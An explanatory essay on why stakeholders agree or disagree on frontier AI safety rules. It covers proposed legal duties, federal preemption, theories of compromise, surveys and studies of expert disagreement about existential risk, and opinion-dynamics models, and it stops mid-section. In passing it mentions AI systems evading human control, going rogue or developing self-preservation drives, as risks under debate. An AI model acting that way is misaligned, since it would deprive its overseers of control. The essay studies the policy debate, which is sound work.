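# How Stakeholders with Opposing Views Reach or Fail to Reach Agreement on Frontier AI Safety Rules

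## What agreement on frontier AI safety rules means and who has to agree

Frontier AI safety rules are legal duties on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. By the end of 2026, several US states and the European Union had adopted such rules in some form, while Congress had passed no comprehensive law. Companies, researchers, campaigners and governments still disagreed about how dangerous the models are, what the law should require of their developers, and which government should set the rules.

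### Frontier AI and the rules in dispute

A foundation model is an AI model, such as those behind well-known chatbots, that a developer trains on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) reserves the term "frontier AI" for foundation models capable enough that they could severely harm public safety, for instance by helping an amateur make a biological weapon or by evading human control. The definition includes models that could have such abilities, even if nobody has shown that they do. Dangerous abilities may appear unexpectedly in a new model, and once the model is released, its safeguards may fail and copies may spread, so a rule that applied only after proof of danger would often come too late.

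Anderljung and colleagues, a group of 24 that included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, admitted that "could do severe harm" is hard to write into a statute. They suggested using computing power as a first approximation, and US legislators have mostly done so. The main House bill of 2026 covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations), according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). This number is useful because someone can check it, but better data or cleverer algorithms can produce a leading model with less computation.

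The duties under discussion differ a great deal in what they would cost a developer. Roughly from the lightest to the heaviest:

- A published safety plan commits the developer to explain in public how it looks for severe risks and what it will do about them.
- Incident reporting requires it to tell an authority about safety failures by a deadline.
- Whistleblower protection gives employees who disclose a danger a legal remedy if the company punishes them.
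- Registration requires the developer to tell a regulator which frontier models it is building.
- Compulsory risk assessment makes it test a model for dangerous abilities and decide on release in the light of the results.
- An independent audit has outsiders check whether the developer did what the law, or its own plan, required.
- Liability makes it pay for harm that it caused, often on the ground that it breached a "duty of care", a duty to take reasonable precautions.
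- Licensing forbids it to release a model, or perhaps even to train one, without permission.
- A power to block releases lets an authority stop a particular model that it judges unsafe.

Utah's HB 286, a state bill that failed in 2026, is a fair example of the lighter proposals. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), it would have required developers above the 10^26 threshold and earning at least $500 million a year to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days. It would also have given whistleblowers a right to sue. Senate negotiators wanted stricter rules, including both a duty of care and the power to block unsafe models, as *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September. Some proposals go further. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the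 law firm Crowell & Moring, mentions compulsory "kill switches", which would shut a model down, and bans on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

### Who has to agree

Very few people legally have to agree. A federal statute needs a majority in both the House and the Senate and the president's signature, unless two thirds of both chambers override a veto. In practice, a bill usually also needs 60 of 100 Senate votes to end debate. A state law needs the approval of the legislature and normally the governor. Other stakeholders matter because they have something these officials want or fear.

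Frontier developers have the most to offer or withhold. They learn first what their models can do, and they can open those models to outside testers or keep them closed. They can adopt a practice before the law requires it, which makes the requirement easier to accept, or they can challenge the requirement in court or keep a product out of a state. Smaller firms have less to offer, but legislators listen to them because heavy paperwork falls hardest on small companies. Developers of open models have an unusual way to refuse, because they publish the model itself for anyone to download and no later order can recall the copies.

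Investors can supply or withhold capital and campaign money. Trade associations lobby on behalf of many firms and can offer a legislator the industry's public support, but they cannot guarantee a veto. In May 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members are technology companies, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast.

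Safety researchers can endorse a rule as experts, or decline to. An audit rule also needs qualified auditors, many of whom are researchers. AI ethics and civil rights groups, which tend to focus on harms such as discrimination and surveillance, can lend a bill legitimacy, mobilise members against it, or sue. Legislators seem to value the endorsements. The office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Democratic sponsor of the House bill, quoted nine organisations praising it.

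State legislators can act without waiting for Congress, and only Congress can pass a statute that overrides their laws. The federal executive can sign or veto bills, enforce laws or leave them unenforced, and pressure states. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent and then failed in the Senate, though this sequence doesn't prove that the letter caused the failure. Foreign governments decide what a developer must do to sell in their markets and whether to bind their own developers. If one refuses to bind its own developers, everyone else has a reason to hesitate.

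The public influences these rules through its votes. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll from the November 2026 midterms in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That figure combines AI models with data centers, so it shows that voters care but not which safety rule they want. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers. The president is still a Republican, so neither party can make federal law alone from January 2027.

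### Four things to agree on

When two parties say they agree about AI safety, they may mean any of four things. They may agree on the facts, for example that current models can find flaws in software. They may agree on the size of the risk, which does not follow from the facts. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that automated flaw-finding might eventually help defenders more than attackers, if defenders patch faster than attackers break in. The parties may also agree on the text of a rule, or on who has the authority to make it.

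People who agree that AI needs more oversight can still disagree about how it should work and who should have authority over it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel in Washington on December 1, 2026, where all three speakers thought AI needed more oversight: Doug Fiefia, the Republican state representative who wrote HB 286; Matt Schruers, who heads the CCIA; and Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group. When asked about audits, they raised different problems. Fiefia worried about companies choosing and paying their own auditors, Schruers wanted lawmakers to define first what an audit would measure, and Butler doubted that existing agencies had the expertise to oversee AI. They disagreed more about authority. Schruers wanted one national standard. Fiefia wanted states to keep matters such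 as deepfakes and children's safety and to leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. Butler wanted Congress to match the strongest protections that any state had adopted.

People can also nearly agree on what a rule should say but strongly disagree about who should have the authority to set it. HB 286 and the House bill use the same computing threshold and cover many of the same subjects, yet the House bill as introduced would have barred states from adding new duties in those areas.

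### Floors and ceilings

This last dispute is about preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for Congress, traces it to the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, which makes federal law supreme over conflicting state law. Congress can preempt state law explicitly in a statute, or courts can infer that it meant to.

Suppose Congress required developers to report incidents within 30 days, and Utah required 15. If the federal rule is a floor, developers in Utah must still report within 15 days. If it is a ceiling, Utah's deadline no longer applies and they have 30. A state deadline of 60 days would have no effect in either case, because developers would still have to meet the federal one. A ceiling gives companies a single rule to follow, but if that rule is weak, it can leave the public with less protection than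 the states had already provided. A floor avoids that problem, but companies then face a different rule in each state that chooses to be stricter.

Congress can also choose an intermediate settlement. It can preempt some subjects and spare others through a savings clause, which protects named kinds of state law. It can add a sunset, which Duke University (2022) describes as an automatic repeal. Or it can limit preemption to a fixed period, such as the three years in a June 2026 House draft reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Fiefia responded to that idea by calling three years "a lifetime in AI".

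Even if a preemption clause is carefully worded, courts can find that a state law outside it obstructs the purpose of the federal law, as Adkins and colleagues warn. Parties who agree on a federal floor may therefore still end up in court. Congress does not typically preempt state law without putting a federal rule in its place, according to a review of earlier technology laws by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank. A company that wants preemption will therefore usually have to say which federal duties it would accept in exchange.

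### Consensus, compromise and agreement without shared reasons

Parties reach consensus when they accept the same rule for broadly the same reasons, and a compromise when they accept it for different reasons and each has given something up.

The drafting of Italy's constitution after the Second World War is a clear example of a compromise in which the two sides agreed on words that each could interpret in its own way. Christian Democrats wanted the text to declare marriage indissoluble, and left-wing parties did not. Damele describes in *Argumentative Hypocrisy and Constituent Debates* how Aldo Moro for the Christian Democrats and Palmiro Togliatti for the Communists settled on a provisional wording that called the family a "natural society" and left out indissolubility. Communist deputies then voted so that the phrase would pass.

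People can sometimes agree on a rule without anyone making concessions. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for cases in which people accept a result, and perhaps a modest reason for it, without agreeing on the deeper principle. *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein, 1994) gives the example of protecting endangered species. One supporter believes that humans have duties to nature, another cares about stable ecosystems, and a third hopes that some obscure plant will yield a medicine, but all three can vote for the same law. Similarly, a researcher who fears that humans will lose control of AI and a consumer advocate who worries about fraud might both support AI incident reporting without persuading each other. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) recommends that people who are stuck on an abstraction move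 to something more particular.

People can also agree on a general rule without agreeing on what it requires. Legislators have often created agencies by agreeing that regulation must be "feasible" or "reasonable" and leaving others to work out what the word required. A duty of care for AI developers would be this type of agreement, because nearly everyone can support reasonable care until a court has to decide whether a particular company took it.

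It is unclear how far Sunstein's idea applies to legislatures. He developed it mainly for judges, who must decide the case in front of them, and this obligation pushes them towards whatever narrow ground they share. A legislature has no such obligation and can adjourn without changing the law.

### Arguing and bargaining

The political theorist Jon Elster distinguishes two ways of reaching agreement, arguing and bargaining. When people argue, they try to persuade each other that something is true or right, and their claims are judged by whether they are valid. When they bargain, they exchange threats and promises, which are judged by whether they are credible. Real negotiations mix the two. A union and an employer trade threats over a wage, but they also argue about the expected rate of inflation. Elster remarks in *L'usage stratégique de l'argumentation* (2005), the French translation of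 a 1995 essay, that nobody can bargain over that rate any more than over tomorrow's weather.

Elster is mainly interested in why people who have a stake in the outcome argue anyway. One reason is that someone who seems to stand on principle looks less likely to back down, so others give way sooner. Listeners with no stake of their own may also be open to an impartial reason when a selfish one would hardly move them. Public-interest language makes it harder for outsiders to find out who really benefits, and a social norm discourages naked self-interest. Finally, a fair-sounding reason lets the losing side give in without humiliation. Elster adds that none of this would work unless some people really were impartial and everyone knew it.

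Listeners grow suspicious when an argument for the public good fits the speaker's interest too neatly, so a rich man who wants a tax cut does better to argue for one that also reaches some of the poor. The CCIA argues for preemption by appealing to a public benefit. Its chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions. That is a good reason to check them, but it does not make the estimate wrong.

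A speaker can also present a threat as a warning. In a threat, the speaker says what they will do, while in a warning they describe what will happen regardless of them. Schruers told the December panel that inconsistent rules might lead some services to withdraw from states where compliance became too difficult. He phrased this as a warning, but he speaks for companies, which would make the decision to withdraw, so a state legislator has to guess whether Schruers is making a prediction or starting a negotiation.

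Elster assumes for the sake of analysis that everyone is purely self-interested, though he calls this unrealistic. He quotes Tocqueville's observation that political parties are good at convincing themselves of whatever suits them at the moment. A lobbyist may therefore believe everything they say, which makes it very hard to tell sincere arguments from strategic ones by listening.

Whether negotiators meet in public also matters. Elster compared the Philadelphia convention of 1787, which met in secret, with the French constituent assembly of 1789 to 1791, which met in public. In secret, delegates could state their interests and change their minds, and they bargained hard, including over a deal between the slaveholding and the commercial states. In public, they had to present their interests as principles and found it harder to back down. Two assemblies are thin evidence, since they differed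 in much besides secrecy. If the pattern holds, though, outsiders get a distorted view of how AI legislation is negotiated, because hearings, open letters and panel discussions are public, while most of the bargaining over a draft bill is private.

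## What the parties disagree about

Suppose two legislators disagree about whether the law should make AI developers hire outside auditors. The reason they disagree determines what could settle the matter. If they disagree about whether companies have hidden safety failures, they can look for records. If they disagree about whether audits make companies more careful, they can study industries that already have them. If only one of them expects dangerous models by 2030, they can watch for early signs, but mostly they have to wait. They may also discover that one uses "safe" to mean "under human control" and the other uses it to mean "free of bias", in which case clarifying what each means would help more than a study. If one would accept a small chance of disaster in return for faster medical progress and the other would not, more information won't help much, and they will have to bargain.

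### What opposing arguments about existential risk turn on

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to find out which of these kinds of disagreement dominates the debate about AI risk. They took nearly every episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. Fridman interviews researchers, executives and others, usually for two or three hours, so his guests have time to explain their reasoning. The researchers broke each guest's case about AI into premises of five types:

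- A factual premise describes how things are or were, for example that states have avoided using bioweapons.
- A forecast describes how things will be, for example that superintelligence will arrive gradually.
- A causal premise links one thing to another, for example that wide access to AI stops any one actor from gaining a lasting lead.
- A definition fixes what a term covers, for example what counts as a genuine relationship.
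- An evaluative premise judges something to be good or bad.

A DeepSeek model and an Anthropic model each summarised what a guest had said about AI's risks, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 checked both summaries against the transcript and wrote a final version. The three models then extracted each conclusion and its premises, including those the guest had left unspoken but the argument needed. The unspoken premises matter because speakers often don't state their values. The models judged 42.5 percent of the evaluative premises to be implicit, compared with about 9 percent of the factual ones.

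For existential risk, the danger that AI causes human extinction or something comparably final, this produced 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. The researchers paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. The models classified 82 percent of these pairs as disagreements, meaning that one person could not hold both conclusions.

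The models then looked for premises that contradicted each other and sorted these clashes into roots and derivatives. They classed a clash as a derivative if they judged that it would disappear once the speakers settled another one.

Koçak and colleagues compared each type's share of the roots with its base rate, which is its share of all the premises in the two arguments. They needed this comparison because guests state many more facts than forecasts and so have more chances to disagree about facts.

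| Type of premise | Share of premises (base rate) | Share of root disagreements | 95% interval for the difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% | +6.4 to +16.9 |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% | +11.1 to +19.0 |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% | −23.5 to −15.6 |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% | −7.9 to −2.7 |

Definitions make up the small remainder. About two thirds of the roots are causal claims or forecasts, and only about one in nine is a value judgement. People tend to build arguments on facts that nobody disputes, so the low figure for facts is less surprising than it looks. The low figure for values is more informative, since many people assume that optimists and pessimists about AI disagree because they care about different things.

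### LeCun and Yampolskiy

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks people overstate its catastrophic risks. He expects AI systems to become smarter gradually, so engineers can add safeguards along the way, much as they made jet engines safer over decades. If some systems go rogue, he argues, people can use good ones against them. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, by contrast compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that such control would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a hundred years or more, while the system kept modifying itself.

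The models found seven clashes between these arguments and classified three as roots:

- Will capability arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up? The models called this a forecast.
- Can many good AI systems make a catastrophic failure recoverable? They called this causal.
- Does the historical pattern, in which people find countermeasures to each new technology, apply to risks that allow no second chance? They called this factual.

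The four remaining disagreements all depend on whether advanced AI will arrive gradually. They concern step-by-step safeguards, built-in obedience, whether better systems are also safer, and whether the jet engine or the perpetual motion machine is the better comparison. Both men regard extinction as unacceptable, so on this reading they do not disagree about values.

That reading is mostly convincing, but two points are doubtful. No historical record could settle whether past countermeasures are a guide to an unprecedented danger, so the "factual" root is another question about how the world works. The two men also seem to apply different standards. Yampolskiy says nobody can guarantee permanent safety, and LeCun says people can manage the risk. Someone could believe both if they thought a small permanent risk was worth taking, and how much risk to accept is a question of values. Legislators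 have to answer that question when they choose between requiring reasonable precautions and banning a product until its maker proves it safe.

### What changes with the topic

Koçak and colleagues ran the same analysis on two other debates. In the debate about jobs, forecasts made up 47.8 percent of the roots, against a base rate of 18.9 percent, because the speakers mainly disagreed about whether new work will replace the old as it has before. In the debate about AI companions, values and definitions appeared more often than their base rates, but neither difference was statistically significant, and the debate contained only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions.

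One pair from the jobs debate bears directly on regulation. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs, but only Dalio concludes that governments should treat this as an emergency. Two of their four root disagreements are about cause and effect, and two are about values, including whether a change that is good on average calls for urgent help to the people it hurts. This is only one pair, so it is weak evidence, and value judgements were rare in the jobs debate as a whole. But Dalio argues for a policy as well as making a prediction, and a policy argument needs a premise about what governments owe people.

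The main reason for caution in applying the study to AI legislation is that it covers opinions about risk, not about rules. The guests also all came from one podcast, which leans towards science and technology. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they did not check the later sorting into roots and types, which language models did.

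All the statements were also public, and Elster's work on negotiation suggests that a guest with a financial interest is unlikely to offer it as a premise. Guests from industry were less likely to be pessimistic than others, which might reflect self-interest, inside knowledge, or worried people avoiding industry jobs. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about motives, but they point out that an adversarial collaboration, in which opposing experts worked through their differences for months, also traced the dispute more to forecasts and causal models than to values.

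### Beliefs that come in clusters

If the disagreement is mostly about how AI works, experts should be able to reduce it by learning from each other. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) examined why experts might fail to do this. Field emailed 1,090 people with training or experience in machine learning, most of whom had published at a leading conference, and 111 replied. They answered questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best humans.

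Respondents' answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to say that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. The other group saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation. These views correlated with how soon respondents wanted AGI. Those who wanted it soon gave the statement that we can just turn off misbehaving AIs an average rating of 3.4 out of 5, while those who would never build AGI gave it 1.8.

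Field suggests that sceptics may simply not know the safety literature. Only 21 percent of respondents knew "instrumental convergence" fairly well, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. People who knew the term were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that answer. Causation may also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

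Field tested this in the survey by randomly assigning each participant one of four short texts. Three were warnings about technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the change could have been due to chance. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, and they read for only a few minutes, so the result is only weak evidence about the effect of longer exchanges.

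The sample has other problems. Around ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship that Field had also attended, and people interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply. Still, the agreement across professions is notable. Seventy-seven percent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17 percent thought safety work often slows progress and wastes time.

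### How the same evidence can support different conclusions

Takahashi (2026), in *Why Conclusions Diverge from the Same Observations*, offers a theory of why the same reports leave people further apart than one might expect. He writes a conclusion *y* as

*y* = Infer(*W*, *o*; *θ*),

where *o* is the evidence, *W* is a person's model of how the world works, and *θ* describes how that person reasons with it. Two people can share *o* and still differ in *y* because *W* or *θ* differs. In statistical language the conclusion is "non-identifiable", meaning that the evidence alone does not fix it. Takahashi gives *θ* four parts: which grounds a person trusts, how many possibilities they keep in play, how much it takes to change their mind, and how far ahead they look.

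He applies this to AI regulation with a deliberately simplified contrast. A precautionary person gives weight to worries that are hard to document, such as loss of control, keeps worst cases in mind, prefers fixed rules and thinks about irreversible damage. A promotion-oriented person trusts benchmarks and economic statistics, focuses on the most likely outcome, prefers rules that are easy to revise and thinks about the downsides of delay.

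The time horizon alone can make a large difference. Takahashi represents it with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later outcomes. In a hypothetical example, someone with a yearly factor of 0.99 gives a harm 20 years away about 82 percent of its full weight (0.99 to the 20th power), while someone with a factor of 0.9 gives it about 12 percent. The two could agree on every fact and forecast about a model and still vote differently on a bill.

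Over time, the way people reason also shapes what they notice, and their models of the world drift apart. Takahashi contrasts people who have mostly studied successful innovation, and who expect early use to lead to improvement, with people who have mostly studied accidents, and who expect a lack of regulation to lead to disaster. Each can take the same incident report as confirmation. His remedy is to look for an observation *o*\* to which the two models assign clearly different probabilities:

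|*p*ᴬ(*y* | *o*\*) − *p*ᴮ(*y* | *o*\*)| > *δ*,

where *δ* is whatever gap both sides accept as meaningful. For LeCun and Yampolskiy, this might be an experiment on whether well-behaved AI systems can catch and stop a rogue one, although Yampolskiy could reply that success with today's systems says little about superintelligence.

Takahashi presents no data, so his account describes possibilities rather than findings about real stakeholders. He also treats the time horizon as a setting of the reasoning process, but it is at least partly a value, because better reasoning cannot determine how much a person cares about harm to people 20 years from now. His framework is most useful as a warning that people can agree on every premise and still weigh them differently.

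### Whether disagreement about risk leads to disagreement about rules

Field's respondents who feared AI more also wanted developers to build it more slowly, but wanting slower development is not the same as supporting a rule. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the public in several countries, gives more direct evidence because it covers both perceived risk and support for regulation. Support was higher among people who saw AI as a high risk and among people who knew more about it. Political ideology and trust in government had no clear effect, though parties in a legislature may still divide over a particular bill.

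Whole groups can still disagree about risk but agree about regulation. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) describes a study in which US voters thought large-scale risks from AI were more likely and more serious than AI experts did, yet both groups favoured regulation. Similarly, in a Pew survey, experts were more optimistic than the public, but both wanted more regulation.

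If people weigh a rule's expected benefit against its cost, even roughly, disagreement about risk will matter little for light rules and a great deal for licensing or bans. Suppose a disaster would cost 1,000 units and a rule would halve its probability. Someone who puts the probability at 1 percent expects the rule to save 5 units, and someone who puts it at 20 percent expects it to save 100. Both should support a rule that costs 2 units, as incident reporting might, but only the more worried person should support one that costs 50.

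Expert opinion on particular measures is broadly consistent with this, although the evidence is indirect. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), 76 experts rated 27 measures against four large-scale risks. The most popular were incident reporting and, before release, outside audits and risk assessments, which experts tended to favour for every risk. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) surveyed 51 specialists, and 98 percent agreed with risk assessments, tests for dangerous capabilities and outside audits. Only 72.5 percent agreed that developers should notify a government body before deployment, but just under 10 percent disagreed and the rest were neutral or unsure, so the lower figure reflects hesitation more than opposition.

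Both surveys measured agreement about good practices, which is weaker than agreement that the law should require them. People who specialise in AI safety are also more likely than most to favour safety measures. Neither result shows what a sceptical engineer or a legislator would accept.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, consulted a broader panel of 272 experts, who rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers. On average, the panel gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophic outcome within five years if governments and companies took no further precautions. "Catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses, which is a much lower threshold. Despite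 their wide range of concerns, the experts placed most of the responsibility on the same two groups, the developers of general-purpose AI and the bodies that govern them. This agreement on who should act is useful to legislators, but it doesn't settle what those groups should be required to do.

The wording of a survey question can also make experts look more divided than they are. In a poll discussed in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, half of the AI researchers who answered put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 5 percent or more. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main US association for AI research, objected that merely asking the question promotes the idea. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked 4,260 researchers in mid-2024 to name their biggest worry, and only 3 percent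 of the answers concerned existential risk.

These results are compatible, because someone can think extinction is 5 percent likely and still worry more about misinformation. A campaigner could quote either figure as evidence that experts agree with them. The researchers in the later survey agreed more about regulation, and almost all of them thought regulators should consider how AI affects different groups of people.

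### Safety, ethics and the other camps

The best-known division among researchers who want AI rules is between AI safety and AI ethics. Safety researchers mostly study how to keep very capable systems under human control, while ethics researchers mostly study present harms such as discrimination. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter that asked laboratories to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but some ethics researchers attacked it for putting speculative risks ahead of harm the industry was already doing.

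Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe two opposing complaints. One is the "distraction argument" that attention and money are limited, so each hour spent on extinction is an hour not spent on people whom AI harms now. The other is the "scoping argument" that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague for an engineer to build into a system.

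To see how far apart the two communities are, Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They sorted papers and authors by the keywords they used and counted who wrote with whom. They found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one community, and just 5 percent of the papers supplied more than 85 percent of the links between the two. The division is less clean than these figures suggest, because 51 percent of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields. Co-authorship also doesn't measure whether researchers agree.

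Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, argue that the division between AI safety and AI ethics researchers is partly a stereotype, but they accept that some differences are real. Safety researchers find it more plausible that AI could escape control, the kind of forecast that dominates the podcast debates. The two groups also tend to hold different values. Safety researchers lean towards protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers lean towards helping those who already carry the heaviest burdens. Better forecasts would therefore resolve only part of the disagreement.

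Distrust also contributes to the disagreement. Critics of the safety community point out that talk of extinction can help AI companies by making their products seem powerful and drawing attention away from privacy and copyright. An ethics researcher who believes this may be suspicious of a safety rule because a company supports it.

Even so, Bristow and colleagues find that both groups think technology companies take too little responsibility, and that they support many of the same policies. Both support impact assessments, for example, which developers can use to look for discrimination as well as dangerous capabilities. Sunstein described this kind of agreement, in which people support the same policy for different reasons. It would be harder to keep if Congress offered rules on catastrophic risk in exchange for overriding state laws on discrimination, because one group would lose protections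 it wanted so that the other could get the rules it wanted.

Many people fit neither camp. Bristow and colleagues mention open-source developers, security specialists, start-up investors and people in poorer countries, and list many questions on which opinions vary, from whether intelligence can be measured to whether openly published models are dangerous. Their paper is an essay, not a survey, but data from O'Donovan and colleagues support it. When researchers named their greatest worry, each category accounted for less than 11 percent of the answers.

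This variety may make agreement easier, because people with an unusual mix of opinions can be what Bristow and colleagues call "surprising validators". For example, a researcher who thinks extinction scenarios are absurd but still wants independent audits can recommend them to people who would ignore the same advice from a safety campaigner.

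## Models of how exchanged arguments change opinions

A sceptic who recommends audits to other sceptics will change the debate only if those sceptics adjust their views. Researchers in the field of opinion dynamics write rules for how people adjust their views, then work out where a whole group would end up. The rules are far simpler than real conversations, but they show which assumptions about individuals are enough to produce agreement, a lasting gap between views or two opposing camps.

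Most of these models represent an opinion as a number. In the examples below, 0 means complete opposition to licensing frontier AI models and 1 means complete support. A campaign group starts at 0.9 and a developer at 0.1.

### Repeated averaging

The simplest model takes its name from the statistician Morris DeGroot, who published it in 1974. In every round, each person replaces their opinion with a weighted average of everyone's opinions, including their own:

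*x*(*t*+1) = *W* *x*(*t*)

Here *x*(*t*) lists the opinions in round *t*, and *W* is a table of weights. Each row of *W* shows how much weight one participant gives to each opinion, including their own, and adds up to 1. If the campaign group and the developer weigh both opinions equally, each moves to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 in the first round and stays there.

If the campaign group gives its own opinion a weight of 0.8 and the developer gives its own 0.6, their opinions are 0.74 and 0.42 after one round and eventually converge to about 0.63. This is closer to the campaign group's starting position because the group gives the other side's opinion less weight than the developer does. In this model, people gain influence by being hard to persuade, whether or not they are right.

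The survey *Recent advances in opinion propagation dynamics* (2020) states that a group reaches consensus if and only if some power of *W* has a column in which every entry is positive. *W*ᵗ describes the combined effect of *t* rounds, so the condition means that at least one person's starting opinion eventually influences everybody. Two groups that ignore each other don't meet it. Neither do two people who each replace their own view with the other's, because they will swap opinions forever.

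Almost any connected group meets the condition, so averaging models predict agreement nearly everywhere. This was a problem because real communities often stay divided. In 1964, the psychologist Robert Abelson wondered "what on earth one must assume" to get a divided community out of such a model (quoted in Banisch and Shamon, 2022, *Validating argument-based opinion dynamics with survey experiments*).

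### Parties tied to their starting positions

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen offered one answer in 1990. In their model, each party listens to others but stays partly tied to the position it started from:

*x*ᵢ(*t*+1) = *λ*ᵢ Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ(*t*) + (1 − *λ*ᵢ) *x*ᵢ(0)

The sum is DeGroot's weighted average. The number *λ*ᵢ, between 0 and 1, is party *i*'s susceptibility to influence. If everyone has *λ* = 1, the last term disappears and the model reduces to DeGroot's, so the two parties in the example meet at 0.5.

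If both have *λ* = 0.5, the campaign group moves to 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70, and the developer moves to 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30. The average is still 0.5, so further rounds give the same result and bring them no closer.

A fixed economic interest could be such a tie. A developer that would lose revenue under licensing might find an argument for licensing persuasive and still drift part of the way back whenever it considers the lost revenue. This is only an illustration, since nobody has shown that companies behave like this. The tie could also come from a deep conviction, a reputation or a promise to members, and the formula would still give 0.70 and 0.30. An observer who sees two parties stop at those positions therefore can't tell whether interest or principle is holding them there.

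Unequal ties to initial positions affect the outcome even when they are weak. *Asymptotic analysis of the Friedkin-Johnsen model* (2018) shows that as everyone's susceptibility approaches 1, the parties come very close to consensus, but generally not at the value DeGroot's model gives. If the campaign group has *λ* = 0.99 and the developer has *λ* = 0.98, with equal weights as before, they end up at about 0.37 and 0.36. Both values are well below the midpoint of 0.5 because the developer's tie is twice as strong. If the campaign group had no tie, it would move all the way to 0.1.

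In a version of the model described in *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), each person has a private opinion that never changes and a public one that responds to the public opinions of others. On that interpretation, the developer that moves from 0.1 to 0.30 has changed what it tells a hearing but not what it believes.

Real negotiations usually run over several rounds, and the outcome depends greatly on whether the parties stay tied to their original positions or to where the last round ended. Wang, Swartling Sennhed and colleagues (2026) study the second case in *Intransigence or compromise*, linking Friedkin–Johnsen discussions so that the final opinions of one become the starting opinions of the next. For the campaign group and the developer, with *λ* = 0.5, the gap halves in each discussion: 0.70 and 0.30, then 0.60 and 0.40, then 0.55 and 0.45.

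Wang and colleagues also add a vote after each discussion, with the median opinion as its result. Anyone whose opinion is further from the result than some limit *τ* refuses to move in the next discussion, and everyone else compromises. They prove that opinions always settle if every member can influence every other, directly or through others. They also prove that the group reaches consensus if *τ* is at least half the distance between the two most extreme starting opinions. In the example, half that distance is 0.4. With a limit of 0.3, both sides would reject the midpoint and stay at 0.9 and 0.1.

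The votes can give a lone dissenter great influence. In one of their examples, four people start at 0 and one at 1, and everyone weighs all five opinions equally. The group converges on the average, 0.2, without votes, but on about 0.71 with them, because the dissenter refuses to move until the other four have come most of the way. This is a mathematical result about imaginary voters. Real majorities can outvote a holdout, so the result is more relevant where the holdout's consent is necessary, as it can be in a legislature or a treaty negotiation. Wang and colleagues report that others have applied the chain of discussions, without this voting rule, to the talks that led to the 2015 Paris climate agreement.

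### Ignoring opinions that are too far away

People can also fail to agree because they dismiss anyone whose opinion is too different from their own. Models with this assumption are called bounded confidence models. In the best-known one, by Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause, each person moves to the plain average of all opinions within a distance *ε* of their own, as *The bridges to consensus* (2021) explains:

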